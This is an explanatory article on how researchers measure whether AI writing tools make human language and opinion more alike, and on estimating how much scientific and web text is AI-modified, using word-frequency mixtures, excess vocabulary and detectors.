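# Measuring how far AI makes human language, opinion and moral expression more alike

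## What it means for people's language and views to converge

Convergence, or homogenization, is a fall in the differences between people or between the texts they produce. Interest in it has grown since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and very many people began to draft and edit their writing with the same few AI systems. Some of the wording typical of those systems has since appeared in human speech. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argued that the effect could extend beyond wording. In their account, the models tend to produce common phrasings and mainstream opinions, users absorb both, and the range of human perspectives and ways of reasoning shrinks. Evidence for one step in this argument settles little about the others.

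### Language models and their style

A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that writes or edits text on request. It produces text by repeatedly calculating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, given the words so far, and picking one. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and writing is among the leading uses. But Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reported that in February 2026, 24% of US adults used chatbots daily and 51% did not use them at all.

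To build these systems, developers first train a base model on an enormous body of text. This model can continue a passage but does not reliably follow a request. Developers then tune it on sample instructions with suitable answers, and afterwards on answers that people have compared and ranked, so that it produces more of what the raters liked. Even slight preferences among raters can add up. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) recruited raters, who chose the text with more AI-favoured words 52.4% of the time.

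The tuned models have a recognisable style. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave several models about 500 words of a human text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human had written next. The tuned models wrote dense, noun-heavy prose whatever the genre. GPT-4o, then a current OpenAI model, used "tapestry" and "camaraderie" at more than 150 times the human rate. Untuned base models wrote much more like humans.

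The sameness may begin before tuning. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tuned a small base model on examples that included the metaphor "time is a sandwich", then asked it 100 times for a metaphor about time. The model did not produce the sandwich metaphor, and in 48 cases it called time a river. It did learn the odd metaphor after five to seven repetitions. Fortier and colleagues concluded that the preference for stock answers is already in the base model and that tuning brings it out and strengthens it.

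Convergence matters because many institutions treat public text as evidence of what people want. Ministries read letters sent to consultations, social scientists infer mood and personality from posts, and AI developers train new models on web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. A thousand similar letters could mean that a thousand people agree, or that they used the same assistant. AI rewriting also makes text a poorer guide to its author. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on a study of more than 880,000 texts, reported that AI rewriting made computer models six percentage points less accurate, on average, at identifying writers' personal characteristics.

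### Four changes that are easy to run together

*AI-modified text* is text that a language model wrote or changed substantially, whoever signs it. *Uptake* means that people use, without AI help, words or patterns that are especially common in language models' output. *Convergence of texts* means that texts become more alike, whatever the cause. People themselves can also change in their attitudes or values. An *attitude* is a person's own view of an issue, which researchers measure by asking in private and without AI help. A *value* is a lasting standard, such as fairness or loyalty, by which a person judges many issues.

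A writer's text can change without the writer's opinion changing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political propositions and to write a paragraph on each. An AI model then used each person's rating, notes or paragraph to write another paragraph, which the person could edit freely. Readers who did not know which paragraphs were AI-assisted judged the writers of those paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. The writers had rated their agreement before the model wrote anything, so readers were attributing to the writers a difference that was only in the text.

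Uptake can occur without AI-modified text. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. The choice between "mug" and "cup" didn't involve anyone's opinions. The group also did not necessarily become more alike, because the word each person heard was chosen at random, so the chatbot influenced some people toward one synonym and some toward the other.

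Texts can also converge without AI. Liu (2026), in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, analysed six million comments from two political forums on the discussion site Reddit, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts and let a computer calculate how similar the texts are). In r/AskConservatives, the squared distance between the average left-wing and the average right-wing comment fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022. The drop ended before ChatGPT came out. Liu did not test why it happened, and it does not show that people's opinions became more similar.

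People's wording can also converge without their ideas converging. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs published for contests on Kaggle, a data-science site. Many programs need an arbitrary starting number for their random choices. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set one used 42, an old programmers' joke that AI assistants repeat. The literal wording of the code became more alike after ChatGPT's release, but Burtch found no comparable narrowing in how contestants approached the problems.

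People's attitudes can change even if they write nothing themselves. Röttger and colleagues showed AI-assisted paragraphs to another group of readers, and found that the paragraphs were more persuasive when the AI had distorted the writer's position more. A change in attitude doesn't necessarily involve a change in values. For example, someone persuaded to support higher rail fares may still be judging them by the same idea of fairness as before.

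### Shift and convergence

A *shift* is a change in the average of what a group says or thinks. *Convergence* is a decrease in the spread around that average. The usual measure of spread is the variance, which is the average of each person's squared distance from the mean. Suppose five people rate their support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 10, and answer 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The mean is 5. The squared distances are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, which add up to 20, so the variance is 20/5 = 4.

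| Scores | Mean | Variance | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 4 | Starting point |
| 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6 | 4 | Shift without convergence |
| 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 | 5 | 0.5 | Convergence without shift |

In the second row, everyone has moved up by one point, so they disagree as much as before. In the third row, the average is unchanged, but most of the disagreement is gone. A study that reports only averages would miss this drop in disagreement.

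A shift in the average and a narrowing of the spread often occur together. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI assistance raised the average confidence that readers saw in the writers and lowered the standard deviation from 24.1 to 20.5. The spread narrowed because writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unconfident gained 18.3 points from the AI, while those who had already seemed confident gained 2.6.

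The same distinction applies to words. Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, points out that a form favoured by AI can diffuse, becoming more frequent, while variation among speakers holds steady or even grows. To show convergence, a researcher has to find that competing forms are becoming less common across the population. Han adds that language alone cannot show convergence of thought, which would require separate measurements of judgment or reasoning.

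### When different people are writing

A group's texts can grow more alike without any member changing, because people join or leave. This is a composition effect. If the people who scored 2 and 8 in the five-person example leave and two newcomers who score 5 replace them, the scores become 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, and the variance drops from 4 to 0.4. A composition effect can just as easily produce a shift.

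Membership turnover can easily make an online forum's comments more alike, even if no individual's writing changes. Liu found that in r/AskConservatives, people who first commented after December 2022 wrote 73% of the later comments. Among right-wing users, newcomers' comments were more alike than those of long-standing members by 0.005 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. That difference is tiny, but so are many of the effects that researchers look for in such data. Liu also followed individual authors. If AI were drawing people towards a common way of writing, each author's comments should have become more similar to the rest of the group's after ChatGPT's release. In three of the four groups studied, they became slightly less similar, and in the fourth there was no change.

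Turnover among writers is harder to rule out when a text comes from an office rather than one person. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) tracked the em-dash, which many people associate with AI, in press releases from members of the US Congress. Its frequency more than doubled in 2025 after four stable years. AI assistance would explain the increase, but so might the new staff who arrived after the 2024 election, and a single change over time is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

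The cleanest way to rule out a change in who is writing is to follow the same people over time. Burtch repeated the Kaggle analysis on contestants who had published code there before ChatGPT existed, comparing each with their own earlier work. The wording of their code still became more similar to their rivals', so an influx of novices cannot fully explain the convergence. When researchers cannot follow individuals, they can weight the data to hold the mix constant. Visokay and colleagues did this when they compared AI use on prominent and obscure websites, weighting the two groups to have the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain types.

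### Comparing before and after November 2022

Comparing a measure's average before and after ChatGPT's release ignores the *pre-trend*, the direction in which the measure was already moving. For example, the share of Kaggle programs using 42 was rising by about 0.31 percentage points a month before the release, so this comparison would attribute growth to ChatGPT that would have happened anyway.

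An *interrupted time series* deals with this by fitting a line to the earlier months and asking whether the later months depart from it. Burtch used the standard equation:

y = b₀ + b₁t + b₂Post + b₃(t × Post)

y is the measure, and t counts months from the release, so it is negative before then. Post is 0 before the release and 1 after. b₁ is the slope before the release, b₂ is any sudden jump at the release, and b₃ is the change in slope. For the number 42, there was no detectable jump, but the slope rose by 0.92 points a month, to about 1.23.

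*Difference-in-differences* adds a comparison group. The analyst subtracts the change in a group that the event should affect less from the change in a group that it should affect more. If similarity rises by five points in the more affected forum and by three in the other, the estimate is two points. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) applied the method to comments in information-seeking and control communities, and found no relative rise in machine-written comments. The estimate depends on an assumption about how the groups would have changed without the event. Liu's estimate of the difference between right-wing and left-wing groups was 0.04 standard deviations when each group kept its own earlier trend, but −2.6 when Liu imposed a common trend on both.

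Allowing separate trends does not make the regression reliable either if the real trends are not straight lines. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, simulated data in which nothing changed in December 2022. Two groups' comments came from the same pool, but one group's became 30% shorter during 2019 and 2020 and then stayed that length, which made a commonly used similarity score fall and then level off. The regression extended the early decline past 2022 in a straight line. The actual scores were above that line, which produced a statistically significant break in 55% of runs.

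*Synthetic control* builds a comparison rather than finding an existing one. To study "delve", a word that early versions of ChatGPT overused, Yakura and colleagues found a weighted blend of other words whose combined frequency in podcasts had tracked that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. They estimated ChatGPT's effect from the gap that opened between the two afterwards. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more frequent than the blend 13 to 18 months after the release. They didn't choose the other words for their similar meaning, because ChatGPT may well have affected close synonyms too.

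Any of these designs can be rerun on false dates. Liu tried more than two thousand, and the difference between right and left at ChatGPT's release ranked at an unremarkable 60th percentile. Yakura and colleagues ran the same test on the words that ChatGPT most favours. They found almost no acceleration when the 18-month follow-up ended before the release, and it appeared only once the follow-up reached the release.

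## How the share of AI-modified text is estimated

Writers seldom say that a language model helped them. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked 200 computer science papers from February 2024 by hand and found two that disclosed using a language model. Researchers therefore have to infer the share of AI-modified text from the wording.

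They all start from the same arithmetic. Call p the share of human-written sentences that contain a certain word, q the share of AI-modified sentences that contain it, and α (alpha) the unknown AI-modified share of a collection. The word should then appear in a share f of all the sentences:

f = (1 − α)p + αq

Rearranging gives α = (f − p)/(q − p). Suppose people use a word in 1% of sentences (p), AI uses it in 5% (q), and it appears in 2% of the sentences in a collection (f). Then α = (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 25%.

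The hard part is finding p and q. Mixture estimation measures both from sample texts. The excess-vocabulary method projects p from earlier years and does not need q. A third approach runs a detector, a program that labels each text as human or AI, and corrects the count for the detector's known errors.

### Mixture estimation

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* to study peer reviews, the reports in which scientists assess each other's papers. Their human reference set was reviews from the 2018 to 2022 editions of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. For the AI set, they gave a language model papers and the review questions and had it write reviews. They then calculated how often each adjective appears in human sentences and in AI sentences, leaving out technical terms. They chose adjectives over nouns, verbs and adverbs because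 adjectives gave steadier results.

One word would give a shaky estimate, so the method uses all the adjectives together. P(x) is the probability that a human-written sentence contains exactly the adjectives found in sentence x and lacks all the others. It is a product, with a factor p for each adjective present and a factor 1 − p for each one absent. Q(x) is the same for AI. (Multiplying in this way treats words as independent of one another, which is only roughly true.) The estimate is the value of α that maximises

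log L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

where the sum runs over every sentence in the collection. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the α under which the observed sentences would have been most probable. With a single word it gives the same answer as the simple formula. If 20 of 1,000 sentences contain the word, α = 0 predicts 10 such sentences and α = 50% predicts 30, while α = 25% predicts exactly 20.

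To check the method, Liang and colleagues mixed human-written and AI-written reviews in known proportions and compared the estimates with the true AI share. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points for two conferences and within 2.4 for a third, a robotics conference whose reviews were not used to build the reference sets. The best detector they tried on the same task was off by up to 6.2 points on familiar material and 11.2 on unfamiliar material.

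Realistic AI text is harder to produce for scientific papers, because a model that sees only a title will invent the results. In their later study, Liang and colleagues had a model condense a human paragraph into an outline and then write a full paragraph from it, which gave them two paragraphs with nearly the same content but different wording. They took their word frequencies for human writing from 2020 papers and ran the test on 2022 papers, so that ordinary drift in scientific English would show up as error. When the AI share was between 0% and 25%, the error stayed below 3.5 percentage points, but the method overestimated low shares and underestimated high ones. Its estimates for four groups of abstracts from November 2022 ranged from 2.4% to 3.4% of sentences, although ChatGPT came out only on the last day of that month.

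These tests show that the method works if the AI reference set resembles the AI text that people submit. Nobody knows how closely it does. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) cite two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024. One estimated the AI-modified share at 35% and the other at 18%, a difference they attribute to the choice of prompts and models.

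The human reference set can be a poor match too. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, ran the mixture method on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. It attributed 1.9% of ordinary papers to AI, but 13.1% of review papers (including surveys and position papers). Very little of this text can actually have come from AI. Perhaps review papers have always resembled language model output more than other papers do. Anyone comparing two kinds of text would want to run this check on both, and Elazar and Antoniak corrected their later estimates for this error.

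### Excess vocabulary

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, wanted to make an estimate without guessing how scientists prompt their models. They borrowed the idea of excess mortality, which compares deaths during a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. Using 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, they fitted a straight line to the frequency of each of 26,657 words in 2021 and 2022 and extended it to 2024. They left 2023 out of the fit because AI might already have affected it. A word's excess is its observed frequency in 2024 minus its expected frequency.

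For the word in the example, the excess is 2 − 1 = 1 percentage point, which gives a lower bound of 1% on the share of AI-modified sentences. The true share is 25%. The bound is so low because the method does not use q, so it has to allow for AI putting the word in every sentence. In that case, a few AI sentences would account for the whole excess. In the example, only 5% of AI sentences contain the word.

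Combining marker words raises the lower bound on the share of AI-modified abstracts. Kobak and colleagues counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a set of markers. A set of 291 rarer words gave a lower bound of 13.6%, and a set of ten common words with no overlap, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave 13.4%. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected, but it is so rare that it adds little to the total. "Potential" had a smaller relative increase but was more useful, because the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

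Something other than AI could have caused the excess. To see how unusual it was, the team repeated the calculation for every year from 2013 onwards. Before 2020, no word exceeded its expected frequency by more than one percentage point. The Covid pandemic then produced large excesses, but in topic words like "lockdown". In 2024 the excess was almost entirely in style words like "notably", two thirds of them verbs, so a change in research topics probably doesn't explain it. One weakness of the method is that it projects the expected frequency from a line through two points. Such a line always fits perfectly, so the fit doesn't show how far off the projection might be.

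*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) applied a simpler marker-word count to full papers from all fields and also produced an estimate above 10% for 2024.

Holzwarth and colleagues fitted their line to 60 months of data instead, and they tightened the bound. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, against an expected 33%. The plain excess is 17 points. But an AI-modified abstract that would have contained "these" anyway adds nothing to the excess. The gain of 17 points came out of the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, so the AI-modified share is at least 17/67, or 25%. In symbols:

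α ≥ (f − p)/(1 − p)

They then looked for a set of marker words large enough that nearly every AI-modified text would contain at least one. With such a set, q is close to 100%, so the bound is close to the true share and they treat it as an estimate. This method gives 31% for abstracts from 2024, while the older method gave about 14% on a similar collection.

In simulated collections of 100,000 texts, the new estimate was within two percentage points of the truth at every AI share from 0% to 100%. But the simulated people used the marker words exactly as often after AI arrived as before, so the simulation checked the arithmetic without testing the main assumption about how often people would use these words without AI. Errors in that assumption change the estimate more when the set of words is large, because most human texts then contain a marker too. Suppose 95% of papers contain a marker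 and the projected figure without AI is 84%. The estimated AI share is 11/16, or 69%. If 90% of papers would actually have contained a marker without AI, the correct share is 5/10, or 50%.

The published shares also measure different things. Liang and colleagues estimate the share of sentences that are AI-modified, and Kobak and colleagues the share of abstracts. When Holzwarth and colleagues analyse full papers, they estimate the share that contain any AI-modified text. If one sentence in ten were AI-modified in every paper in a journal, the first measure would be 10% and the last 100%. A marker is also more likely to appear in a longer text. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 54% of the Methods sections from December 2025, but in only 32% when they took a random 255-word passage from each.

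### Detectors and the correction for their errors

Binoculars, a detector that Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) presented in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, works from predictability. Text from one language model usually looks predictable to another, while human text contains more surprises. The standard measure of surprise is log-perplexity, the average of −log(probability) over the words of the text, using the probability that the model gave each word. On its own it is easy to fool. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, and the result looked more surprising than the average human text, simply because of its subject. Binoculars therefore divides by a second number, which measures how surprising one model's predictions for the same passage are to another, similar model:

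score = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

An odd subject raises both numbers, so their ratio stays low if a machine wrote the text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the cut-off of about 0.90, and Binoculars correctly labelled it as AI-written. In tests on news, stories and student essays, the detector identified over 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000.

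Pangram, a commercial detector, is a neural network trained on labelled examples. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how their company trains it. They train a first version on human documents paired with AI-written ones on the same subject. They then run that version over a large pool of human documents, have language models write counterparts to those it wrongly flags as AI-written, and train again on this harder collection. They reported 99% accuracy on about 2,000 documents.

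Independent tests have mostly been favourable. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and a competitor, GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models, and neither misclassified any. A detector with a true error rate of about 1.5% could still classify 200 texts without a mistake. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (2026), the biologist Richard She ran Pangram on 1,000 papers from 2021, and it labelled all of them human.

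Detectors can raise more false alarms on web pages than on test texts. Visokay and colleagues used a smaller, openly available version of Pangram, with a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of the human texts in a standard test collection. It flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Most of these flags were false alarms, since the commercial version flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

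Errors of this size need not spoil an estimate if their rates are known. A detector's flag behaves like the word in the first example. It appears on some human texts, at the false-positive rate, and on most AI texts, at a rate known as the sensitivity. The same formula applies, and statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen adjustment:

α = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

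If a detector flags 5% of human pages and 75% of AI-modified ones, and it flags 19% of a collection, the AI-modified share is (19 − 5)/(75 − 5) = 20%.

The false-positive rate is easier to measure than sensitivity, because old texts provide plenty of writing known to be human. Measuring sensitivity requires text known to be AI-generated, and the result depends on which text the researcher picks. The open version of Pangram detected 90% of AI-generated English in the labelled collections that Visokay and colleagues gathered, but only 73% after excluding texts from the same source as its training data. Using the higher figure would have understated the AI share of the web by about a fifth. Even among the remaining collections, sensitivity to any AI involvement ranged from 66% to 100%. In the example above, where 19% of pages were flagged, the estimated AI share would be 23% at the lower sensitivity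 and 15% at the higher.

Visokay and colleagues built this uncertainty into their model, with separate error rates for different languages and kinds of page. They also ran Binoculars on the English pages. A second detector adds information only if it makes different mistakes from the first. On old human pages, the two detectors' mistakes overlapped about as much as expected by chance: both flagged 5,278 pages, compared with an expected 5,422. On AI text they tended to miss the same pages, which lowers the estimate of the AI share somewhat.

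### Hard cases

The rows below use the word from the first example to show what happens when an assumption fails. In each row, the researcher still assumes that people use the word in 1% of sentences and that AI uses it in 5%.

| What has really happened | True AI share | Sentences with the word | Mixture estimate | Excess vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | 25% | 2% | 25% | at least 1% |
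| A newer model uses the word in 3% of sentences | 25% | 1.5% | 12.5% | at least 0.5% |
| Authors delete the word from AI text until it is as rare as in human text | 25% | 1% | 0% | at least 0% |
| People have adopted the word and use it in 2% of sentences without AI | 0% | 2% | 25% | "at least 1%", which is false |
| New authors join, and human use falls to 0.5% | 25% | 1.6% | 16% | at least 0.6% |

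Real estimates combine many words, which helps only if the words do not all go wrong in the same direction.

**Light grammar editing** has little effect on the mixture method's estimate because it leaves most of the vocabulary unchanged. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct the typos and grammar of human reviews, the estimated share hardly moved, and the same test on scientific papers added about one percentage point. When a model expanded a reviewer's own outline into full prose, the method counted the result as AI, which fits the definition of AI-modified text. The excess-vocabulary method doesn't distinguish between these uses and counts any edit that happens to add a marker word.

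Detectors disagree about texts written partly with AI. Visokay and colleagues tested them on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written together with AI. The open version of Pangram flagged 94%, while Binoculars flagged 34%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measured false alarms by running Pangram and GPTZero on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both detectors very rarely labeled these essays "AI", but false alarms became much more common for Pangram when the label "mixed" also counted.

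**A newer model with different habits** makes a reference set out of date, though some habits carry over. Liang and colleagues built a reference set from GPT-3.5 alone and could still measure text from its successor, GPT-4. The excess-vocabulary method needs no AI samples, but its word list also ages. So far it has aged slowly, and almost all the 379 marker words from 2024 were still unusually common in 2025. Detectors may also do worse on newer models. Richard She removed the abstract, introduction or discussion from ten papers and had four models write replacements. The detector Pangram flagged every section from three of the models as fully AI-generated. For the fourth, the newly released ChatGPT 5.1, it gave the same result for seven of the ten abstracts, eight of the introductions and nine of the discussions. Some current sensitivity figures come from test collections that date from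 2023, so they may be off for the models people use now.

Authors who delete marker words lower the estimate from both word-based methods and may distort comparisons between countries. Kobak and colleagues found a much smaller excess in papers from Britain and Australia than in papers from China and South Korea. They point out that native speakers might use AI just as often but be better at noticing and removing its odd phrases. Deleting a few words should have less effect on a detector that responds to the whole passage, but heavier rewriting seems to blur the signal. Pangram gave more in-between scores to papers from 2025 than to earlier ones, which She interprets as a sign that authors had revised AI drafts by hand.

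**People adopting the words themselves** is the most serious problem for the excess-vocabulary method, because its result is then no longer a lower bound. Experiments on speech by Yakura and colleagues show that this happens. Kobak and colleagues, and later Holzwarth and colleagues, expect the effect to be smaller and slower than that of direct AI editing. That is a plausible judgement for 2024, but it is not a measurement, and a projection from 2022 gets less reliable every year. Detectors are also affected, since a false-positive rate from old pages holds only while people keep writing as they did then, so Visokay and colleagues let the rates shift after 2021.

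False positives from early detectors mainly affected non-native English writers. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of essays from TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students. Emi and Spero reported that Pangram flagged none of the 91 essays in that test, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by students at Asian universities. These figures come from the company that makes Pangram, but the tests are public. Detection is now weaker for AI text in languages other than English. The open version of Pangram caught 36% of it and the commercial version 71%.

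Word-based estimates can be wrong if the mix of authors changes. In 2022, 92% of biomedical papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one of the marker words that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries, against 79% of papers from elsewhere. If the share of papers from mainly English-speaking countries falls, the expected frequency for the whole collection is too high and the estimated AI share is too low. Estimating each group separately avoids this, but the 92% figure has little room to rise, which makes estimates for mainly English-speaking countries less precise. The standard error is 14 percentage points for Canada and 2 for China.

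### Sound totals, unreliable verdicts

In the first example, a sentence that contains the word has a 62.5% chance of being AI-modified, and a sentence without it has a 24% chance. Neither figure is high enough to justify accusing anyone of using AI. But 100,000 independent sentences would be enough to estimate the overall share, 25%, with a standard error of about one percentage point. The word appears in some unmodified sentences and is missing from some modified ones, but both errors occur at predictable rates, so the formula can subtract the expected number of errors without identifying any of them.

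An estimate of the total number of AI-modified pages can be accurate even when many of the flagged pages were written by people. Suppose a detector flags 5% of human pages and 75% of AI-modified ones. If 200 of 1,000 pages are AI-modified, it flags 150 of them and 40 of the 800 human pages. Correcting the count of 190 for the detector's error rates gives the true total of 200, but 21% of the flagged pages are human-written. If only 20 of the 1,000 pages were AI-modified, the detector would flag 15 of them and 49 human pages. The corrected total would still be right, but about three quarters of the flagged pages would be human-written.

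A larger sample reduces only random error. If the error rates used are wrong, an estimate from a million pages will be very precise but still wrong, so the checks on old texts and known mixtures matter more than the size of a study.

The correction does not help in judging a single author. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI. Visokay and colleagues cite the case as a warning against treating a detector's score as proof of who wrote a text.

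## How much of scientific papers, peer reviews and other writing is AI-modified

Andrew Gray of University College London made an early count of AI-assisted papers by tracking words such as "intricate" and "meticulous". According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing*, he concluded that a language model may have had a part in at least 60,000 papers, slightly more than 1% of those published in 2023. Holzwarth and colleagues now put the share at 19% for biomedical papers from 2023 and 89% for those from December 2025. The two estimates for 2023 differ mostly because of their methods. The rise from 19% to 89% is much better evidence that use has grown, because it comes from applying one method to successive years.

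### Scientific papers

Liang and colleagues estimated the AI-modified share of sentences in 1.12 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024. By the end of that period, the share had reached 22.5% in computer science abstracts and 18.0% in electrical engineering, but only 8.9% in 15 Nature group journals and 7.7% in mathematics. The sampling error is under one percentage point for computer science and mathematics. The method's own error matters more for the low figures. In November 2022 it already attributed 2.5% of sentences in mathematics abstracts to AI, so up to a third of the 7.7% may be spurious.

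Kobak and colleagues found traces of AI in at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024. In the later count, which covered full papers from all fields, Gray found them in more than 10% of that year's papers.

Estimates for 2025 are mostly far higher. *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (Siler, 2026) scored 7.3 million articles from four large publishers on how often they used 228 words that suddenly became common after 2022. By this measure, AI had influenced 12% of articles in 2023 and 57% in 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues analysed 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers and estimated that 52% of those from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025 contained AI-modified text. But in a study by She of papers from 13 well-known biomedical journals, the detector Pangram classified at least one passage as AI-written in only 12.4% of papers from 2025 and in almost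 none from 2022 to 2024.

The most recent large estimate is for astronomy. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, counted marker words in the full text of 207,111 papers. Their reference set was 392 papers whose authors state that they used a language model. They chose this over generating AI text themselves, so they did not have to guess how astronomers prompt a model. They estimate that 20% of papers had AI assistance in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026.

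The method assumes that authors who don't disclose their AI use write marker words as often as those who do. If the disclosing authors use them twice as often, the 2025 estimate rises by 22 percentage points, and if they use them half as often, it falls by 4. The 2026 estimate depends more on this assumption because AI-assisted papers have become harder to distinguish by their marker words, which they used at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 but 1.5 times in 2026. Use of "delve" has been declining since mid-2024, while use of "underscore" is still rising.

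Two other estimates for 2026 are much lower. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, examined nearly all US doctoral dissertations in science and engineering since 2019. They found no AI writing before 2023, but found some in 29% of the dissertations filed in 2026. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran a detector on a sample of 11,954 published philosophy papers and put the share of AI text at about 12% by 2026.

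| Study | Texts | Period | What the percentage counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts | September 2024 | Sentences | 22.5% |
| Liang and colleagues | Mathematics abstracts | September 2024 | Sentences | 7.7% |
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | Abstracts | At least 13.5% |
| Gray | Papers in all fields | 2024 | Papers | Over 10% |
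| She | Papers in 13 biomedical journals | 2025 | Papers with a passage that a detector flags | 12.4% |
| Siler | Articles from four publishers | 2025 | Papers with AI-influenced wording | 57% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Open-access biomedical papers | 2025 | Papers with any AI-modified text | 77% |
| Saad and Ting | Astronomy papers | 2025 | Papers with AI-influenced wording | 54% |
| Saad and Ting | Astronomy papers | First half of 2026 | Papers with AI-influenced wording | 87% |
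| Gross and colleagues | US science and engineering dissertations | 2026 | Dissertations with AI writing | 29% |
| Noichl | Philosophy papers | 2026 | Text | About 12% |

Authors almost never report this use. In 2025, 0.81% of astronomy papers declared it, or about one for every 66 papers with traces of AI. Saad and Ting checked 150 papers in which their search had found no declaration, and they found none either. Almost all the declarations mention grammar, clarity or language editing, which many journals allow. Fewer than 5% of the dissertations from 2026 disclosed AI use.

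### Why figures for the same year differ

For biomedical papers published in 2025, the table has one estimate of 12.4% and another of 77%. Both could be right, because they measure different things.

Estimates of AI use can double depending only on the length of text counted as one unit. Using one method on the same 2025 papers, Holzwarth and colleagues found AI-modified text in 77% of full papers, 53% of abstracts and 36% of random 255-word passages. Liang and colleagues count sentences, which are shorter still, so their estimate of 22.5% of sentences is compatible with AI use in a much larger share of computer science abstracts.

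Estimates also differ because some are lower bounds, which explains the gap between the 13.5% and Holzwarth and colleagues' 31% for biomedical abstracts from 2024. Dmitry Kobak, who worked on both studies, at first suspected a mistake in the newer calculation, according to a Chinese news report by 王 (2026), *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*. Siler's 57% is probably low as well. His method compares how often articles used the 228 words before and after 2022, and assumes that the rates for human and AI-assisted articles never overlap. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that they do, so the method misses AI-assisted articles that use these words no more often than some human authors do.

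The 12.4% figure is low mainly because of its threshold. Pangram judges passages of several hundred words and flags those that look AI-written as a whole. It can therefore miss a paper in which AI only smoothed some sentences, though word counts may still detect the change in vocabulary. The sample also excluded Methods sections and came from prominent journals, some of which seem to publish very little AI text. The 12.4% is best read as the share of papers with a substantial AI-written passage that the authors left largely unchanged, a group that word counts cannot isolate.

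Estimates also depend on how often people would now use the marker words without AI. Saad and Ting got 54% by assuming that human use kept rising at its pre-2020 pace. If human use stopped rising in 2020, the estimate for 2025 is 80%.

Saad and Ting also found a problem with the method that produced the 77% and 89% figures. They tested it on astronomy papers, replacing the marker words with words like "galaxy" and "redshift", which there is no reason to expect language models to overuse. The method should have returned zero, but it returned 51%, more than the 47% it gave for real marker words. The main text of the median astronomy paper had grown from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once.

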